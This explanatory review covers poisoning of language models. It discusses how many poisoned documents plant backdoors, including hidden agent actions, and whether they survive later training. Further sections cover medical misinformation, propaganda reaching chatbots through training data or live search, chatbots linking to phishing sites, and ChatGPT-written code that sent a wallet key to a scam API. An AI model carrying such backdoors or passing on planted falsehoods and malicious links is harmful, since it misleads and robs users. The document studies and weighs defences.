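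Later work suggests that more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a hidden action in an agent across 161 fine-tuning runs of a model with 4 billion weights. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and often learned it with about 1,000 or more. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

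In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attack that succeeded 92.7% of the time on a coding agent needed to poison 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, it never succeeded at any of the three model sizes tested. These low-dose runs were not repeated, and the models had gone through all the later training that turns a language model into an agent. The attack may have failed because the behaviour is harder to teach than gibberish, because of the later training, or both.

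### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives a realistic version of the fine-tuning that developers do before releasing a model.

The researchers did test whether further training would remove the backdoor that made models switch to German. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. But this fine-tuning directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have little reason to do it.

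Other results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Backdoors that make a model output gibberish, known as denial-of-service backdoors, may last longer. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoors, one persisted through both fine-tuning and preference training in an earlier experiment that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. That share is hundreds of times larger than the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

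It is also unclear whether the effects of poisoning persist more in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that they did. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. All their models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

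### Getting 250 documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents to the datasets directly. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope they were collected and passed filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of this for text posted as public comments on web pages, using a sample of crawled pages and the filters from one openly published dataset. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real websites.

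About 3.4% of pages had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may understate the difficulty, because it leaves out some of the protections that websites use against automated comments, and private developers may filter differently.

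The odds are probably worse for gibberish, because the 0.13% figure is for comments in fluent English, which quality filters are less likely to reject. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, only 1.2% of the gibberish poison survived rewriting, compared with 65% of the fluent false claims. If both percentages apply, an attacker would have to try around 16 million pages to get 250 gibberish documents into the training data.

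Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has poisoned it. But filtering is harder if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset. If an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into the raw collection, a filter that removes 99% of them still leaves 250.

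## Wrong answers about medicine and the news

In laboratory experiments, models gave harmful medical advice more often when a tiny share of their training data was misinformation. Such advice is harder to notice than gibberish. Chatbots also repeat false news stories from propaganda sites, though most of the evidence suggests they find these stories by searching the web while they answer.

### Medical misinformation in the training data

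In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. They added false medical text written by AI to the dataset and examined how the resulting models answered medical questions. The attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the poisoned subject may get a false answer.

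One of the subjects was vaccines. When misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on Kowatek's blog as *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. At 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers were harmful. Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, since models trained on web text make medical mistakes even without an attack. But NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the increase in risk as significant even at the lower share.

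The team also estimated what an attack on a larger model would cost. The biggest version of LLaMA 2, an open-weight model from Meta, learned from 2 trillion tokens. Poisoning it in a similar way would take 40,000 articles, which an attacker could generate for under $100. At a share of 0.001%, the arithmetic is:

0.00001 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 20 million poisoned tokens

20 million ÷ 40,000 = 500 tokens per article

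The price covers only writing the articles, which the attacker would still have to get into the training data. The estimate also assumes that the required share stays the same as the dataset grows. Backdoors need a nearly constant number of documents, so 40,000 might be too high. However, the backdoor result may not apply here, because training data contains a great deal of accurate writing that contradicts false claims about vaccines, which isn't the case for a rare trigger phrase.

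The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, TechSpot reports. This is probably because few of the questions concern the poisoned subjects, just as few ordinary test inputs contain a backdoor's trigger. A hospital choosing between models by their scores could therefore pick a poisoned one. The usual ways of improving a finished model, such as rewording its instructions or fine-tuning it to follow them better, did not repair the damage.

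Alber and colleagues had more success checking the output. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up how they are related in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted facts such as which drug treats which disease. It flags statements that the graph does not support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The program works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

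Besides the check's sensitivity, a hospital would need to know how often it wrongly flags good answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 700 of them harmful, and the sensitivity figure applies to whole answers. The check would catch 643 of the harmful answers and miss 57. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the good answers, a rate invented for this example, staff would have 930 false alarms to deal with and might start ignoring the warnings. The method also depends on the graph being complete and up to date, and it would struggle with advice that is dangerous because it leaves something out.

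### How a false answer could reach a patient

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe for a child with asthma. Poisoning does harm only if false articles about the vaccine reached the training data, the model learned enough from them to give the wrong answer, and the parent believes it and skips the vaccination without asking a doctor. Each step can fail, but the later ones are fairly likely to happen because people often use chatbots instead of seeing a doctor.

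Health systems are also adding language models to clinical work, where a professional usually sees the output first. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which no surgeon would act on. A slightly wrong dose or an unmentioned drug interaction would be easier to overlook, especially late in a shift. The attack was a simulation, so no patient received any of these answers.

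A made-up disease got into commercial chatbots. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to screens, to see whether language models would filter it out. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked). The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one stated that the whole paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

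A chatbot could suggest bixonimania to users who had never heard of it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes telling a chatbot about pink eyelids. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The people most likely to get the false diagnosis were therefore those whose symptoms had no obvious explanation, and the diagnosis might have stopped them from looking for the real cause.

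Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how material passes from the web into training data, but the timing suggests that the chatbots were using web search instead. The false answers appeared at most a few months after the first posts, and developers usually need longer than that to collect data, train a model and release it. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the posts the day they appeared. She mentions both training and search as possibilities. The case is good evidence that a false diagnosis can reach patients through a chatbot, but it does little to show that anyone poisoned a model.

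### Two audits of the Pravda network

The same uncertainty affects a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but most of its pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the intended audience was chatbots. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Some researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

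NewsGuard's audit found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, put the figure at 5%. The table compares the two results, and its breakdown of NewsGuard's comes from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

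| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four |
| Answers | One or more per story and chatbot | 416, from 32 repetitions of each question |
| Form of question | Full list not published | Yes-or-no question, with a request for an explanation and sources |
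| Scoring | Repeated, debunked or inconclusive | Supported the claim or did not; cited a Pravda site or did not |
| Result | 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked, 18.2% inconclusive | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |

Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and mixing up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. The first criticism is hard to judge without the full list of questions. The second doesn't fit well with the published breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately.

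The researchers' lower figure partly reflects their choice of questions. Three of the 13 concerned famous claims that mainstream journalists had debunked many times, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Asking for a plain yes or no may also encourage a chatbot to reject a claim, whereas a question that assumes the claim is true invites it to agree. The 416 answers are much weaker evidence about other questions than about the 13 that were asked.

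In their reply, Alyukov and colleagues argue mainly that the false answers come from "data voids", subjects on which few good sources exist. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, it uses whatever it finds. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in none of the 96 answers about famous claims, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

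That argument is weaker than it looks, because data voids may be where flooding the web works. An attacker has little chance of outweighing the world's press on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, but can easily supply the only articles about an imaginary laboratory in Armenia. The team recognises this possibility and replies that Pravda mostly copies stories in bulk without looking for gaps. That is evidence against a deliberate plan to fill voids, but millions of copied articles could still fill some of them by accident.

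The averages also combine very different results for each product. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, while Grok cited it in 6 of its 104 answers and Copilot in 28 of 104, or 27%. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers in the study cited Pravda to support a false claim, so most of the false answers had some other source, perhaps another website, the training data or a hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses.

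### Newer audits

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the general news. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) connects the rise with two changes by developers: chatbots declined fewer questions and could search the web. By January 2026, the rate was a little over 28% for eleven chatbots tested on ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

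In July, NPR and NewsGuard ran a more open test. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. An answer passed only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the answers passed. The rest included both muddled answers and complete failures. In one muddled answer, Meta AI presented an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph.

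NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That objection is fair and applies to all the audits, which measure how systems respond to questions about false stories, not how often people ask them.

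Carl Miller, a researcher at the British think tank Demos, led a study of another Russian operation, a fake human rights group called the Foundation to Battle Injustice. His team took 50 narratives from ten of the group's articles (Euronews, 2026). Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that, of 3,000 answers from five leading models, 16.6% served the operation's aim and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate or under sanctions.

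The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which asked only about data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. But repeating a claim while attributing it to the Russian defence ministry is different from endorsing it. Claude presented 28% of the repeated claims as true and Mistral 48%, so the share of all answers that stated a claim as fact was:

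Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 = 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 = 34%

Russia had not captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When asked eight times whether it had, Mistral sometimes said it had found no evidence, sometimes quoted the ministry and sometimes said yes. A single test of a chatbot can easily miss an answer that the next user will get.

The 2026 figures support a middle position in the dispute. Chatbots reject most false stories that fact-checkers have covered, but fail much more often when few other sources cover the same topic as the propaganda. This fits Alyukov and colleagues' account of where the risk is, but the failure rates are closer to NewsGuard's than to the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues reported.

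### Training data or live search

A chatbot with web access produces its answer from three things:

answer = F(question, retrieved pages, weights)

A chatbot can give a false answer because poisoned training data changed its weights, or because it found a false page while answering. The results look similar to the reader, but in the second case the model itself is not poisoned and would answer correctly if the page disappeared. Miller calls this second method "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for searching before answering, and points out that it works "without touching the model at all". Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

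The simplest way to tell whether a falsehood came from training data or live search is to turn off web search and ask again several times, since answers vary. If the falsehood persists, the model probably learned it or is making it up. Dates also help, because a model can't have learned a story that first appeared after its training data ended. The claim about Volnoye dates from July 2026 and Mistral repeated it in August, so live search is almost certainly responsible.

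Citations are less reliable evidence. A link to a propaganda site suggests that the chatbot read the page, but a missing link proves little, because GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other websites may have carried the same stories, but the sample is too small to establish the reason.

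The best evidence comes from training the same model with and without the suspect material, as Alber and colleagues did for medicine. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, did something similar for political news. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of an open training dataset, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then further pretrained an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters on such news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect.

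Outsiders can't retrain commercial models in this way, so the team tested them by entering the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed the phrases 3–10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on the text. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete them more often. These results show that state propaganda can have a lasting effect on a model's weights. However, the results concern a favourable tone more than specific false claims, and the Chinese state has long scripted news for human readers. Unless someone shows that it published the material to influence models, this is contamination rather than deliberate poisoning.

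InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with imitation encyclopedias and some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The company built at least three of the encyclopedia sites before the hosting provider blocked them. The documents are evidence of intent, but none of the audits shows that a Russian campaign has changed the weights of a commercial model.

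Developers can still act without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training data. Such a filter protects the model's weights, but a company that connects the model to a search engine needs to block the sites there as well. Filtering by source also misses copies on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, and developers rarely exclude Wikipedia.

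A model's apparent loyalties don't reliably predict how it handles disinformation, so it still needs testing. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open-weight models, fine-tuned differently from the same base, on ten contested claims about the war in Ukraine. In Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. An English-only audit, like NPR's or that of Alyukov and colleagues, could miss such a weakness.

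A falsehood that models retrieve from the web can also end up in their training data. A peer-reviewed paper cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, so later crawlers could collect the claim from a more respectable source. Accurate articles can enter the training data by the same route. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that training a model on fact-checks may greatly improve its answers about the false stories they cover.

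## Chatbots that send people to fake login pages

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords, payment details or access to an account, usually by imitating a site they trust. Most phishing starts with an unsolicited message, which a mail filter may block or a wary reader may delete. When a chatbot supplies the link, there is no such message to block or delete. Someone asks where to log in to their bank, opens the address in the answer and types their password into a page the criminal controls.

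Users also have less reason to be suspicious because they started the exchange. In *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026), a press release from the security company ESET New Zealand, country manager Scott Leman argues that people are less likely to question a site when a tool they trust has recommended it.

One person says they lost about $2.1 million this way. According to InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another, followed a link in the answer and connected a wallet. The user then approved a transaction that gave the site unlimited permission to move tokens, and thieves emptied the wallet within seconds. CNews' *Русскоязычный пользователь потерял $2 миллиона, перейдя по ссылке в ChatGPT* (2026) dates the theft to 12 June 2026.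 An investigator later questioned ChatGPT in several languages and never got the link, so it is unclear why the chatbot gave it.

### Netcraft's login test

The most widely reported test of login links is *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, which the security company Netcraft published in July 2025. Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail and technology. The questions were ordinary, such as one from someone who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames (full site names, which can include a prefix such as "login") on 97 domains (the names that people register).

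| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner with no active site there | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated, legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

The headline figure comes from adding the last two rows:

(28 + 5) ÷ 97 = 34%

This is a share of the different domains that the models produced, not of answers or users. A domain counts once whether the models gave it once or 500 times. If there were 1,000 answers with one domain in each, and each of the 33 wrong domains appeared once, 3.3% of the answers would be wrong. If each appeared ten times, 33% would be. Netcraft doesn't give the number of answers, so nobody can work out the real rate from its post. But Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could be sent to the wrong site. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* repeated the mistake, reporting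 wrong answers "more than one-third of the time".

None of the 33 wrong domains was a phishing site when Netcraft checked. A user who followed one would have reached an error message, a placeholder or an unrelated company's site. But a criminal could register an unclaimed domain and wait for visitors. Some of the 28 were "parked", meaning somebody already owned them, so fewer than 28 were probably available to register.

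Techlicious adds that Netcraft doesn't say whether it used a live chatbot that could look up and check links. This matters because a chatbot with web search can copy an address from a page, while a model without search has to reconstruct it from what it learned in training. The GPT-4.1 models are also well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

Netcraft found that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global brands, and attributes this to their being rarer in training data. This finding is likely to hold for longer than Netcraft's percentages. The problem resembles data voids in news. A large bank's address appears thousands of times in a model's training data, but a credit union's may appear only a few times, so the model generates a plausible address instead.

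### Fake pages in live search results

Netcraft also found one case in which a chatbot linked to a working phishing page. Someone asked Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with AI, for the login address of the American bank Wells Fargo. The first link led to an imitation of the bank's site made with Google Sites, a free web page builder. The real address was further down.

J. Stephen Kowski of the security company SlashNext told Infosecurity Magazine that this was the most concerning finding, and he is right that it is more serious than an unregistered domain. But it is one answer from one product, and Netcraft reports no victim. Netcraft also claims that the page reached the top because of the AI, not because of manipulated search rankings, but offers no evidence. Perplexity does search the web, so manipulated rankings could have contributed.

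Two larger tests show that the Wells Fargo link was not an isolated case. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked seven AI search products about the subjects covered by 100 websites known to be malicious, including phishing pages, scams and sources of malware. They rated an answer high-risk if it cited a malicious site without warning the user or pointing to the genuine site.

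The share of high-risk answers to questions in everyday language ranged from 5% for ChatGPT's search to 44% for Grok. Using lists of keywords instead raised the share in four of the products and lowered it in the other three, but the average was about 24% for both types of query. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers derived the questions from malicious sites.

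They also built a website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation of it. Perplexity treated the imitation as the official site with all eight underlying models they tried, and warned users about the original. A bank's site would be harder to displace because many other sites link to it and, unlike either test site, it has a history. A newly launched service would have little more protection than the original test site had.

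The company Podqi ran a more realistic test on shopping. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and whether they shipped abroad. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives the total as 6,795 answers. As Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the share that recommended a risky site was:

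(15% + 8% + 4%) ÷ 3 × 0.57 = 5%

This figure is a share of answers, unlike Netcraft's 34%, and it describes chatbots that people were using in November 2026. But "risky" sites include sellers of knockoffs as well as shops that imitate a real retailer, so not all of them were trying to steal card details. The chatbots again did worse with smaller brands.

Criminals now seem to be writing pages with chatbots in mind. Netcraft counted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a site for publishing software documentation. The pages targeted cryptocurrency users, and many looked like product manuals or help pages. Netcraft believes their clear, fluent style makes chatbots more likely to link to them, but gives no example of this happening. The pages could also deceive people who find them through an ordinary search engine.

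Chatbots may also recommend a business that doesn't exist. In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

### Invented domains and invented software packages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a much larger study of made-up addresses in 2026. It sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two language models and collected 2.1 million different links. Security databases flagged 13,229 of the links as malicious:

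13,229 ÷ 2,100,000 = about 0.6%

Phishing links made up only 16% of the flagged links, or about one in every 1,000 links collected. Two-thirds of the flagged links led to malware. Unit 42 designed its prompts to make the models invent addresses, so these figures are not estimates for everyday use. Both models were also small, low-cost versions released in the first half of 2025.

Another 37% of the links were dead. From these, Unit 42 derived a list of about 250,000 unregistered domains that criminals could buy, a practice it calls "phantom squatting". That number is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Unit 42 classes about 89% of the dead links as invented pages or subdomains on existing domains, which an outsider can't register. That leaves about 88,000 links with an unregistered domain, which can't yield 250,000 different domains but would still give criminals plenty to choose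 from.

Unit 42 then watched for new registrations. It describes five domains that someone registered 23 to 51 days after the models had produced them, although one had also had an earlier owner. One domain hosted a fake version of a national postal service's online marketplace and collected card details, identity documents and one-time passcodes. Another offered a malicious Android app under a postal service's name. Two imitated sports betting companies and targeted people in Bangladesh.

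These scams were real, but it is unclear whether language models influenced the choice of names. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively weaponizing" invented domains, but it has no evidence that any of these criminals got a name by asking a model. The partly redacted names combine a brand with an ordinary word such as "login", "business" or "app", which a scammer could easily think of unaided. In a sixth case, someone had registered the domain of a fake bank site 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42 takes this as support for its theory, but it is equally consistent with people and models both imitating how companies name their websites.

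If criminals registered names from the models' list more often than names from an equally long list of obvious guesses, that would suggest the models are better than obvious guesses at predicting which names criminals will use. Unit 42 reports no such comparison and doesn't say what share of its list criminals eventually registered. The report emphasises that the first scammer built the fake marketplace with an AI coding assistant, but this doesn't show how that person chose the domain.

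The study doesn't identify anyone who reached one of these sites through a chatbot, either. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the tactic results in stolen credentials. The sites were capable of stealing them, but the victims may have arrived through text messages or advertisements.

Programmers face a similar problem when coding assistants recommend software packages that don't exist. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for publishing malicious code under the name of an invented package, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*. An earlier study found that 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models were invented. *The Range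 Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the test in 2026 on five newer models and found much lower rates, although a risk common to all the models remained. Invented login addresses may also have become rarer, but the package results don't show this.

### Whether any of this is poisoning

None of these findings shows that anyone poisoned a chatbot to send people to a phishing page, and most of the links have a simpler explanation.

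| Finding | Likely source of the link | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 33 wrong domains in the login test | The model's weights | Mostly hallucination; the five belonging to other businesses may be mix-ups |
| The fake Wells Fargo page | Live web search | A phishing page in search results, possibly through manipulation |
| Risky shops shown to shoppers | Probably live web search | Unreliable or manipulated search results |
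| Unregistered domains in the 913-brand study | The models' weights | Hallucination |
| 13,229 malicious links in the same study | The models' weights | Hallucination, contamination or a mixture |
| The $2.1 million theft | Unknown | A loss that the victim attributes to a chatbot link |

Unit 42 describes the 13,229 malicious links as hallucinated too, but the models could have memorized some of them. A link that security companies already know about may have appeared in the training data. That would be contamination, unless somebody had planted the link to influence models. The dates rule out memorization only for domains that criminals registered after the models' release.

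The closest thing to deliberate poisoning in Netcraft's post is a campaign to get AI assistants to include a fake Solana service in the code they write. This campaign reaches victims through that code rather than through a chatbot's link to a fake login page.

Poisoning could give a phisher consistency and a choice of target, which hallucination does not. Invented addresses vary from answer to answer, so a criminal who registers one may wait a long time for a visitor, whereas a successfully poisoned model would give the same address repeatedly. The attacker could also target one bank and have the model behave normally for every other. The trigger would be the bank's name, which customers would type themselves. Removing the fake page from search results would not stop the model from giving the link, since the link would be in the model's weights.

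Researchers have produced this behaviour in the laboratory. In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to put a phishing link of their choice into summaries of product reviews. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 to use a chosen web address in example code, which it did in three of four attempts. Four attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a commercial model could learn the behaviour.

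In both experiments, the researchers controlled the fine-tuning, so neither shows that someone could make a public chatbot give out phishing links by publishing pages on the web. Such an attack would probably be hardest against a famous bank, whose correct address appears throughout the clean data, and easier against a small one.

A criminal who fine-tunes a model also has to get people to use it. Suri and colleagues argue that leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or user votes, could attract those users because developers often choose highly ranked models. People also download many models that strangers have altered. Modified versions made up about 38% of downloads of text-generating models from Hugging Face in the month the team examined. One person's compressed copy of a Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, almost as many as the original's 316,000.

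Poisoning would be a slow and inflexible method for most phishers. The address has to be in the training data before the model is released, and the link stops working if a registrar or hosting company takes the site down. A scammer who relies on search results can put up another page the same day.

Attackers can also get a consistent link and a chosen target more easily by configuring a custom chatbot, without changing the underlying model. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes attackers who did this with ChatGPT's feature for building custom chatbots. They named their chatbot "Plus 5.6" so that it would look like an official model. It was on the real ChatGPT website and sent users to a fake security check, which tricked them into running a command that could install malware.

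### Checking links before people follow them

A chatbot's maker can check all the links in an answer before the user sees it, wherever they came from. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace recommends in SC Media that chatbots replace any address the model generated with one taken from a source. This should remove most invented domains, but it would not have removed the fake Wells Fargo page, which was a real search result.

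The simplest check compares each link with a blocklist of known malicious sites. It would presumably have caught the 13,229 links in Unit 42's study, because security databases already listed them. But a new domain has no record, and Unit 42 saw criminals put malicious content online within hours of registering one. The fake Wells Fargo page was on a Google domain, which a blocklist could not ban outright without blocking many harmless pages.

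Software can also judge a page by its address, appearance or code, but it has to trade missed phishing pages against false alarms. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), which used 19,131 real phishing sites, conventional deep-learning detectors were right about at least 97% of harmless pages but missed at least 64% of phishing pages. Luo and colleagues' checker, by contrast, dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers but wrongly flagged 34% of harmless links.

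Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 links, of which 100 are malicious. A checker that flagged 34% of the harmless ones would raise 3,366 false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 malicious links, only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

For login pages, a list of official domains is more promising. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes software that identifies the brand a page appears to belong to, looks up that brand's official address and compares it with the page's own. A chatbot can skip the first step when the user has named the brand in the question. The fake Wells Fargo page would have failed this check, however convincing or new it was, because it was not on the bank's domain.

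The list would be hard to keep complete. Companies open regional sites, change their names and send customers to outside firms for payments, so an out-of-date list would block genuine pages. Small banks and shops, for which chatbots do worst, are also the most likely to be missing. A list of brands would not help someone who asks for a type of service without naming a company, as the user who lost $2.1 million did. It also would not stop a scam on an official domain, such as the fake "Plus 5.6" model.

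Companies could also register the invented names themselves. Netcraft considers this impractical because models will always invent more. Unit 42's disputed total averages 274 domains per brand, which would cost about $2,700 a year if each domain cost $10. A national bank could easily afford that, but it would cover only the names that two models had produced. Netcraft instead recommends monitoring and rapid takedowns, and Unit 42 recommends watching for registrations of predicted names. Both approaches are reasonable, but both companies sell the kind of protection they recommend, and neither post measures how many thefts its approach would prevent.

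Users can protect themselves by opening their bank's app or typing the address printed on their card. A password manager also helps, because it offers a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, so the password won't usually appear on an imitation site. But the user can still type it in by hand.

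## Chatbot-written code that contacts scam sites

A fake login page collects a password only if someone types it in, but a program can send a password or key to a criminal as soon as the user runs it. Many programs contact an application programming interface (API), a web address through which software requests a service such as a payment or a trade. A chatbot that writes such a program often chooses the address too, and the user may not notice it in the code. In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 to a script written by ChatGPT. A later audit found scam addresses in code from all eleven language models it tested.

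### How a trading script emptied a wallet

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, reconstruct the theft from the ChatGPT conversation that the trader published. The trader wanted a script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT first wrote one for Ethereum, the wrong blockchain, and then a general one for Solana, the right one. Both were harmless. The trader then specified that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform. ChatGPT's next script sent the order, along with the wallet's private key, to a fraudulent API.

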